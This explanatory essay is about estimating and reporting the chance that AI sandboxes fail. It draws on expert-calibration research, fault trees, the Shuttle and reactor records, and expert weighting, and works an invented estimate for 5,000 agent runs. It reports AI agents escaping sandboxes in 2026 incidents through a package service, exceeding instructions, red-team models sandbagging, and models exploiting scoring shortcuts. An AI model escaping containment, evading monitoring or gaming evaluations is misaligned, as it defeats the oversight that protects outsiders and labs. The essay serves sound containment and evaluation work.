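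## How well do experts judge the chance that a barrier fails?

The probabilities in a safety case mostly come from human judgment. People decide that a component deserves 99% rather than 95%, usually without a long record of failures to consult. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test of this kind of judgment that Hynes and Vanmarcke ran in 1976 on an embankment built over clay. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialize in soil and foundations, predicted how high the embankment could go before the clay gave way. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

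If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same clay, so one odd feature of the ground could have misled them all. Seven separate embankments would have been a better test. Still, the result fits the profession's wider experience. Christian (2007), in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, concludes that groups of experts tend to estimate average trends well but are overconfident about ranges.

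Physicists also understate their uncertainty, even though they work with much better data. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared the error bars on old measurements with values that physicists accepted later. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the later values lay outside the 98% range, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

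Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, such as that from a badly adjusted instrument. Physicists have to guess how large the systematic error is, and Henrion and Fischhoff found that these guesses were consistently too small. Similarly, evaluators who watch 10,000 runs through the same faulty monitor still have to guess how often it is wrong.

People seem to judge their own accuracy worst when they claim to be nearly certain. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of 9 to 1. Another group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, used extreme odds less often but was still right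 only 83% of the time at odds of 50 to 1 or higher. The participants were not experts and the questions were not about engineering, so the exact figures don't carry over to evaluators. But the lecture's limited effect suggests that warning people about overconfidence isn't enough to eliminate it.

### Paths missing from the list

Evaluators often inspect a sandbox using a list of possible ways out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied what people do when such a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems".

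Some students saw the whole tree and divided 100 failures among the branches. Others saw a tree missing three of the six main branches. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have grown. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
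|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh because, for the same missing branches, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students moved only 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully. Expertise probably helps, but an expert will still underestimate a large gap in a list.

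Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for why people underestimate causes left off a fault tree. The main one is that people judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, and reading a list brings its entries to mind. Ambiguous branches make this worse, because people can assign a missing cause to a branch that is still there.

This research bears more directly on containment than the embankment or the physical constants do, because the engineers and physicists knew which quantity they were estimating. An evaluator with a list of escape paths has to estimate the chance that something will get out by a path nobody wrote down. In a second experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A reviewer who receives an incomplete list may therefore become more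 confident in the sandbox because some escape paths are missing from the list.

As a precaution, reviewers can list the ways a barrier could fail before they see the official list. They can also look for the kinds of causes that experts have overlooked before. Slovic and colleagues give several examples. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problem and took the wrong action. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

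### What OpenAI's staff expected

On 1 July 2026 Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, gave a public talk about the design of the company's sandboxes. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that he warned about intentional and unintentional attacks. He said models might try to help "in an overzealous fashion" and attack their own isolation in the process. He recommended small virtual machines that separate each agent more fully from the computer running it, and said they would make an escape much harder but not impossible.

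By then, agents had already held administrator rights over OpenAI's package service for five days. Bhardwaj had foreseen the hazard and was careful not to overstate what his own barrier could do, but that month's escape went through the package service. A talk about virtual machines can't fairly be expected to cover every other route. Even so, the case largely fits the fault-tree experiments, which suggest that experts pay close attention to the branch in front of them and too little to the rest.

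The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that, after models escaped their environments in tests, OpenAI was also warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

In August, OpenAI explained why its existing monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. The company had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk workloads because they could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

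The July evaluation also combined a capable model with tools, and it turned out to have network access. If staff ranked it lower because they believed its sandbox was sealed, that belief contributed to the lack of monitoring that would have shown it was false. This is only a guess, because OpenAI doesn't say that staff reasoned this way. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to set priorities, since it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. For Astra, its most capable model at the time, OpenAI stopped relying on such a ranking and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including training and evaluation.

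Neither the talk, as The Stack reports it, nor the August statement gives a probability. Bhardwaj might have thought an escape that summer was 2% likely or 60% likely. OpenAI's ranking could still have been correct, because an event in a lower-risk group can happen. These statements show that people at OpenAI took the hazard seriously, but we can't use them to measure how well calibrated those people were.

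### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Before the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the program's 25th mission, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found estimates within NASA ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers estimated a higher risk than managers did.

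NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about 1 in 68 flights. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Two losses are too few to determine the true rate, which also changed as NASA repaired faults, but they are enough to reject the managers' estimate. The engineers may have been too optimistic as well, since NASA later estimated the risk of the early flights at around 1 in 10.

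Hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights without destroying the Shuttle, and NASA officials took this as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Feynman also objected to this reasoning. He compared it to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Evaluators could make the same mistake if agents repeatedly probe a package service without causing harm.

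The reactor record is harder to interpret. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review committee later wrote that it was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it couldn't say by how much. Plous quotes a Ukrainian minister who, two months before the Chernobyl accident, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

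The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. The failure rate observed over that period depends on what counts as a failure.

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors in the largest releases, as counted by the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in 2012: Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 4 | 1 in 3,600 |
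| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 in the US and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Accidents rather than reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |

All of these rates are at least four times the study's figure. Defenders of the calculations reply that the comparison is unfair because the study analyzed two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. In the United States, Three Mile Island was the only core melt at a large commercial plant in roughly 3,600 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would have been about 16%, so the accident hardly refutes the study. Defenders add that operators have improved their plants after each accident, so the old record exaggerates today's risk.

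These are reasonable points, and the evidence against the reactor figure is much weaker than the evidence against NASA's. Even with worldwide data, the study's rate gives about a 4% chance of three or more separate accidents. Another common reply is that many calculations covered only failures that began inside the plant, which excluded tsunamis like the one at Fukushima. The calculations may have been correct within that scope, but people near the plant needed an estimate that included tsunamis.

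### Starting from similar cases

Feynman's report also describes a better way to estimate the chance of failure. A range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets, had looked at the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. At 1 in 100 per booster, the risk from the Shuttle's two boosters alone would be about 1 in 50. This estimate came far closer to the Shuttle's eventual record than NASA's official one.

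The earlier rockets were a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose failure rate serves as a starting estimate. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. The extra care that NASA took with crewed flights could justify lowering the estimate by a factor of perhaps two or four, but the officials lowered it by a factor of thousands.

Dam builders could have used the failure rate of earlier dams to judge new ones, but often ignored it. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. After Idaho's Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been absolutely certain that they had solved the many serious problems that arose during construction. Someone who started from 1 in 300 would presumably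 have raised that estimate after hearing about those problems.

A new kind of sandbox belongs to many classes, and the failure rate can differ greatly between them. Suppose a laboratory has audited 200 sandboxes of all kinds and found an unapproved path to the internet in 10 of them, or 5%. Of the 12 that held agents skilled at hacking, 3 had such a path, or 25%. The new sandbox is more like those 12, but the group is so small that a 95% interval for its rate runs from about 5% to 57%.

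The evaluator doesn't have to choose only one. They can treat the broad class as a certain number of imaginary cases and add the real ones from the narrow class. If they give the broad class the weight of 20 cases, it contributes one failure (5% of 20), and the estimate is:

(1 + 3) ÷ (20 + 12) = 12.5%

The estimate would be about 7% with a weight of 100 cases and 19% with a weight of 5. The weight depends on how much the evaluator thinks hacking skill matters. Because the data don't determine it, the evaluator should show the estimate for several weights.

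Which incidents belong in a reference class depends on what is being estimated. An evaluator estimating how often models exceed their instructions should count both outside incidents that OpenAI announced in August, at Irregular and at AISI. To estimate how often sandboxes leak, the evaluator should leave out the AISI incident, because internet access there was deliberate, and should probably count the various laboratories' incidents at Irregular as closer to one case than to several.

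### Weighting experts by their record

When reference classes are poor, evaluators may have to ask several experts and combine their answers. A plain average gives an overconfident expert the same weight as the others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have done well on test questions.

The experts answer questions whose answers the organizer knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For a sandbox, the organizer might ask how many of last year's audited environments had an unapproved connection, or how many of 20 planted flaws a red team will find in a week. For each question the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. This creates four intervals. Over many questions, the true answers of a well-calibrated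 expert should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke measures how far the actual shares (s) are from these expected ones (p):

distance = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

A chi-square test (with three degrees of freedom, applied to twice the number of questions times the distance) converts the distance into a calibration score, which is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The organizer multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. The organizer can give zero weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

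In this invented example, three experts have answered ten test questions and then estimated the chance that a new sandbox leaks.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Share of the weight | Estimate for the new sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 64% | 8% |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 36% | 3% |
| C | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |

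The weighted estimate is 6.2%, compared with 3.7% for a plain average. Expert C's ranges were the narrowest, but seven of the ten true answers fell outside them, so C's estimate of 0.1% has almost no effect on the weighted result.

In the example, expert B had only one more answer outside the ranges than expert A, which could easily be bad luck, yet B's calibration score is less than half of A's. With only two or three test questions, the score would barely separate a good expert from a poor one.

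Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that early comparisons had tested performance weighting on the same questions used to set the weights. When he tested it on questions held back from the weighting, it beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies. A result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. In 2014 Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani repeated the exercise with 62 studies and many more ways of dividing the questions, and performance weighting did better in most. The method probably helps on average, but it can't be relied on in a single case.

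These tests had to use questions with known answers, but evaluators usually need estimates for questions whose answers are unknown. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok, in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, used Cooke's method on dikes along the Dutch Rhine because engineers often felt that the legally required calculations overestimated some failure probabilities. In the NASA dispute, by contrast, the official figure was the more optimistic one. Dikes seldom fail, so it could take a very long time to find out who is right. Sandboxes are easier to check because an auditor can inspect one for leaks without a long wait.

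### Forecasts that somebody can score

Weather forecasters are quite well calibrated. They give probabilities every day and soon see what happens, whereas an evaluator may never learn whether a sandbox leaked. In a related example, Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that coverage of bird flu almost never included the probability of a pandemic, so the public could not judge the officials who warned of one.

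A forecast about a barrier has to name an event that someone can check, such as "Within 30 days, an auditor who hasn't seen this forecast will find an unapproved path from this sandbox to an outside computer." The audit should cover the sandbox as it was on the day of the forecast. Otherwise, if an evaluator forecasts a 60% chance and the engineers respond by closing the path, the evaluator may get a bad score for a useful warning.

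The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose four evaluators make forecasts for ten sandboxes, and the auditor finds a path in two of them.

| Evaluator's forecasts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% for every sandbox | 0.200 | 1.84 |
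| 2% for every sandbox | 0.192 | 0.80 |
| 20% for every sandbox | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 60% for both leaky sandboxes and one sound one, 10% for the other seven | 0.075 | 0.27 |

For the last evaluator, each of the two leaky sandboxes adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, the sound one rated 60% likely to leak adds 0.36, and each of the other seven adds 0.01. The total is 0.75, or 0.075 per forecast. Despite one false alarm, the last evaluator did much better than the third, who was perfectly calibrated but could not tell the sandboxes apart.

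The Brier score barely distinguishes the first two evaluators, although one was 200 times as sure as the other that a leaky sandbox was sound. The log score, the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), separates them clearly. It seems the better choice for containment, where people often claim very small probabilities. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong.

Ten forecasts are too few to rank evaluators reliably, particularly if the same mistake caused both leaks. The auditor will also miss some paths. Planting leaks in some of the sandboxes helps with both problems because it provides more cases with known answers. The evaluators must not know which sandboxes have planted leaks, or how many there are, and the organizer should score the planted leaks separately, since they may be easier to spot than real ones.

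## How much confidence is enough, and how should it be reported?

Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator who puts the chance of a breach at 2% still has to decide whether 2% is low enough. That depends on how much harm a breach would do, how much the evaluation is worth, how many runs it needs, and what it would cost to lower the risk further. A simple way to weigh these is to compare expected losses:

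expected loss = chance of a breach × harm if it happens

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory values the results of a campaign at $2 million. Another round of testing and repairs would cost $200,000 and would lower the chance of a breach from 2% to 1% on average.

| Harm from a breach | Expected loss if the campaign runs now | Expected loss after more testing, plus its cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
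| $5 million | $100,000 | $250,000 | Run now |
| $50 million | $1 million | $700,000 | Test, then run |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $10.2 million | Don't run |

The extra testing pays for itself once the average harm from a breach exceeds $20 million. Above $180 million, the campaign isn't worth running even after the tests. Rare disasters can account for most of this average. If 95% of breaches would cost $1 million and 5% would cost $1 billion, the average is about $51 million.

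Running fewer tests is another way to lower the risk. If the runs are independent and the risk is small, cutting a campaign from 5,000 runs to 1,250 removes about three quarters of the risk. It also doubles the margin of error in whatever the campaign measures, but the reduction in risk may be worth that. If the main danger is a flaw that would let the agent out on every run, though, a smaller campaign is hardly safer.

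One drawback of more testing is delay. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and after the September incident it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company later said it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A laboratory that fears falling behind will see each week of testing as a greater loss, so standards that also bind its competitors would make it easier to be cautious.

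Expected loss also doesn't account for who suffers the loss. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference with outsiders if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but not if the damage could be unbounded. He quotes a stricter view from Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thinks laboratories should train models this way only if they can guarantee no interference with other businesses. Since nobody can guarantee a probability of zero, Heelan's position probably amounts in practice to a very low limit that a laboratory can't relax, however valuable its own project is.

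### Fixed limits in IEC 61508

Industrial safety engineers already work with such limits. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as an automatic valve that shuts off a pipe when the pressure gets too high. Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory* that the standard specifies both what a safety system has to do and how likely it must be to do it. The standard sorts the likelihood requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

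For a function that the plant needs at most once a year, each level limits the chance that the function fails when needed. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, summarizes SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands. For functions used more often or continuously, the limit is a failure rate per hour. The last column of the table applies the hourly limits to 5,000 agent runs of ten hours each.

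| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of a failure in 50,000 hours at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 39% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 4.9% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.5% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 0.05% |

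Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the pressure in a pipe becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the plant's owners will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, which requires SIL 3.

They then calculate whether the equipment is good enough. The formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) use the failure rates of the parts, how long a broken part stays out of action, and the share of failures with a common cause. The simplest case is a single valve that breaks unnoticed about once in a million hours. If staff test it once a year, a break goes unnoticed for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. The chance that the valve is broken when the plant needs it is therefore about 0.44%, which is only SIL 2. Monthly tests lower the chance to 0.04%, which is within SIL 3.

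Part of this carries over to a sandbox. Configuration mistakes are a little like broken valves, because they appear from time to time and regular checks shorten the period in which they can do harm. But an undiscovered flaw in a package mirror has been there since the software was installed, and repeating the same test every month won't help if that test can't detect it. The rate at which agents get through also depends on how well they search. The same mirror might meet the SIL 3 limit with a weak model inside and miss the SIL 1 limit with a strong one. Once one agent has found the flaw and shared it, failures no longer occur at anything like a constant rate.

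The numbers are also only part of what IEC 61508 requires. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, calls the evidence for a SIL "far more than a quantitative exercise", since it must also cover the system's architecture. A laboratory that claimed a SIL based only on its breaches per hour would be leaving out most of the standard. IEC 62443, a related family of standards for industrial cybersecurity, seems a better model for containment in one respect, because it grades protection by the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker that a system should resist, not by a failure rate.

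AI companies have mostly stated their limits in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks of the most capable models to be "sufficiently minimized" during development. This wording lets the company adapt to new evidence, but people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether OpenAI had met the requirement.

In December, the chief executive and president of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing one. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. A fixed limit on breaches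 would have the same weakness if only the laboratory could measure them.

### A worked estimate for 5,000 runs

Suppose a laboratory plans 5,000 ten-hour runs in a sandbox with a package mirror. A firewall around the whole computing cluster forms an outer barrier. The evaluators want to know the chance that at least one agent will reach a computer outside the laboratory. All the inputs in this example are invented.

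1. An open path. Before testing, the evaluators had 10% credence that somebody had left a path open. A test that catches 90% of such paths found nothing, so by Bayes' rule their credence is now 1.1%. They assume that the agents would find any open path during the campaign.
2. A hidden flaw. They think there is a 10% chance that the mirror has a flaw the agents could exploit, and a 50% chance that at least one run would find and use it. (This corresponds to about 1 in 7,200 per run.) Multiplying gives 5.0%.
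3. Either way past the sandbox. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.989 × 0.95), or 6.0%.
4. The outer barrier. They expect the firewall to fail in 20% of the cases in which an agent has already got past the sandbox. The chance of reaching an outside computer is then 6.0% × 0.2, or 1.2%.
5. A mistake in the analysis. They allow a 2% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and put the risk at 30% if it is. The total is (0.98 × 1.2%) + (0.02 × 30%), or about 1.8%.

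A third of the total, or 0.6%, comes from the fifth step.

The next table changes one input at a time. The plausible ranges are also invented, but there is a reason for each. For the open path, the test's detection power varies from 99% to 20%. For the hidden flaw, the agents are ten times worse or ten times better at finding it. The firewall fails every time if the agent obtains an administrator's password that the firewall shares with the mirror.

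| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled | Plausible range | Total over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open path after testing | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.11% to 8.2% | 1.6% to 3.1% |
| Flaw found and used | 5.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% to 10% | 0.9% to 2.8% |
| Outer barrier fails | 20% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 5% to 100% | 0.9% to 6.5% |
| Analysis is wrong | 2% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% to 12% | 1.4% to 4.7% |
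| Risk if it is wrong | 30% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 5% to 100% | 1.3% to 3.2% |

The outer barrier matters most, whichever way the evaluators analyze the problem. They should probably spend their next week testing whether the firewall stops an agent placed inside a copy of the mirror, with everything it would have gained by taking over the mirror. Improving the test for open paths from 90% power to 99% would only lower the total from 1.8% to 1.6%, although it might look more rigorous.

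More than one input can also be wrong at once. If the firewall shares the password and there is a 12% chance that the analysis is wrong, the total risk is 8.9%. If the firewall fails only 5% of the time and the agents are poor at finding flaws, it is 0.7%. A fair summary would be "about 2%, and plausibly anywhere from 0.7% to 9%".

That range is wide, but it may be narrow enough to make a decision. Suppose the campaign is again worth $2 million. If a breach would cost $5 million, the laboratory should run the campaign even if the chance of a breach is 9%, because the expected loss is $450,000. If a breach would cost $1 billion, the laboratory should not run it even if the chance is 0.7%, because the expected loss is $7 million. If a breach would cost $50 million, the expected loss is between $350,000 and $4.5 million, so more testing could change the decision.

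An average of 1.8% over 50,000 hours is about 4 breaches per 10 million hours, which would fall within the SIL 2 band. Calling this a SIL 2 sandbox would still be misleading, because most of the figure comes from judgments about flaws that may or may not exist.

### Three ways to state the conclusion

Evaluators could report their confidence that the hazard is blocked as a range of probabilities. Only numbers let someone weigh the risk against the harm, and they expose disagreements that words can hide. "High confidence" might mean 80% to one reader and 99.9% to another. If a failure would cause $100 million in damage, the expected loss is $20 million at 80% confidence and $100,000 at 99.9%. Evaluators who give numbers can also be scored on their accuracy later, which can help them improve.

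The case against reporting numbers is that people forget where they came from. A manager who hears "about 2%" may plan around it as if somebody had measured it, and calculating with such a figure doesn't make it more reliable. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which drew on a survey about how people used a model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

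Some evaluators would therefore give only a grade, such as low, moderate or high confidence, with reasons. The reasons can direct readers to the evidence, where they may notice a path missing from the analysis that a percentage would not have revealed. This format also fits well into a safety case. A laboratory can make the grades less vague by tying them to evidence. For example, it could reserve "high" for barriers that a red team at least as capable as the contained model has failed to defeat, after the same team had found most of the flaws planted in a copy of the barrier.

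A grade doesn't show how many runs are acceptable, and evaluators can only guess how to combine "moderate confidence" in a mirror with "high confidence" in a firewall. A grade is also easier to defend after a failure, because "moderate" is compatible with almost any outcome.

The other option is to limit the harm on the assumption that the barrier will fail. Evaluators would give the agents no real customer data, use credentials that work nowhere else, and have someone ready to stop the run. If they still couldn't accept what an escaped agent might do, they wouldn't start the run. The strongest argument for this policy is that it works even when the estimate is badly wrong. Lowering the harm from $50 million to $5 million reduces the expected loss as much as lowering the chance of a breach from 2% to 0.2%. By the rule of three, evaluators would need 1,500 campaigns without a breach to demonstrate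 a 0.2% chance from experience alone.

OpenAI has moved in this direction since July, using layers of safeguards meant to limit the consequences if one of them fails. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about how a model will behave, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access.

But limiting the harm depends on further barriers, which can also fail. In July, AISI contained its agents quickly once it noticed what they were doing, but it didn't notice until three days after the evaluation had begun. Evaluators who assume that a barrier will fail still need to estimate how long an escape would go unnoticed. And some harms can't be limited afterwards. If an agent publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus, stopping it an hour later won't make them secret again.

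A probability range is preferable when evaluators have audits or planted flaws to base it on, and when people's views of the risk differ enough to change the decision. Graded confidence is better for a new kind of barrier with almost no record, if readers have the time and access to check the reasons. Assuming the barrier will fail makes most sense when a breach would be reversible or the laboratory can make it so, especially if the contained system may be better at finding flaws than anyone who tested the barrier. For most campaigns with AI agents, limiting the harm first and then estimating the risk of the harm that remains seems sensible. If a single escape could be catastrophic, the harm can't be limited, and only strong evidence that the barrier will hold could justify the run.

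### What to put in the report

Guidance on reporting AI evaluations has improved, but most of it is about model capabilities rather than barriers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state exactly which claim a test was designed to support and what evidence they have that the result is valid. It separates claims about model capability, claims about safeguard performance, and comparisons between models. A containment claim is mainly about a safeguard, so the test should use the strongest attack the relevant adversary could credibly mount. Giving the attacker an unrealistically large budget, however, can make a problem look worse than it is.

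Evaluators should report the effort spent as a separate entry. OpenAI recommends describing a result as a lower bound if performance was still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was in one of AISI's hacking evaluations. Likewise, if a red team was still making progress when the money ran out, evaluators should say that testing stopped before they found the limit of what the team could do.

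The playbook's checks for misleading results also apply to barriers, with some adaptation. A barrier will look stronger than it is if the red-team model refused to attack or deliberately did badly. If the model recognized a planted flaw from its training data, the model's detection power will look too high. Automated scoring can also be wrong. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered this to about 6 hours after excluding runs in which the model exploited shortcuts. Someone should read a sample of the transcripts before the report counts any run as an escape or a failed attempt.

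OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test claims about a model's tendencies. This is a serious gap for containment, because the risk depends on both whether an agent looks for a way out and whether it could find one.

METR's work covers some of what is missing. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an analysis of whether a developer's own agents could get away with serious harm, which is close to estimating the detection power of the monitoring. METR staff also contributed to two standards mentioned in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). STREAM lists the information that companies should share about their evaluations, so far mainly on chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it has applied its own principles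 in testing with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could write a standard for containment.

The next table shows what evaluators could report for the 5,000-run campaign, again with invented details.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | No agent in the 5,000 runs from 1 to 30 November will connect to a computer outside the laboratory. The chance that this is false is about 2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 9%. |
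| System and conditions tested | The same model, tools, mirror software and network settings as in the campaign, in runs of ten hours, including tasks the model can't solve. |
| Effort | Red-team agents spent 3,000 hours and $150,000 of computing without getting out. The campaign will last 50,000 hours. |
| Detection power | The connection test finds about 90% of open paths. Monitoring staff caught 18 of 20 planted leaks. |
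| Known gaps | Nobody has tested the firewall against an agent that controls the mirror, so the 20% failure figure is a judgment. |
| Expiry | 30 November, or earlier if the model, mirror software or network settings change. |
| What would change the conclusion | A password shared by the mirror and the firewall would raise the estimate to about 6.5%. Another serious flaw in the mirror would stop the campaign until the evaluators had revised it. |

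The entry on gaps should include anything the evaluators weren't allowed to see or publish. Apollo Research's terms for its work at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are a useful example. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavorable findings, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for clearer standards about what developers should disclose to assessors and the public. A reader commenting on the report points to a footnote in which METR acknowledges that companies could leave the process silently at any time. If companies can do that, readers of a favorable report can't tell how many unfavorable ones were never published.

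Evaluators also need to settle some terms before the first run, when there are no findings that could embarrass anyone. After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and who must be told about an incident. AISI told OpenAI about its own agents' behavior on 3 August, six days after containing it.

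The conditions for stopping should cover failed attempts as well as breaches. Mowshowitz would like OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up. In the worked example, 40 blocked attempts to get through the mirror in the first 500 runs would leave the claim true so far, but they would also show that the agents were searching hard. Before allowing the other 4,500 runs, the evaluators should then raise their 50% estimate of the chance that the agents would find a flaw if one exists.
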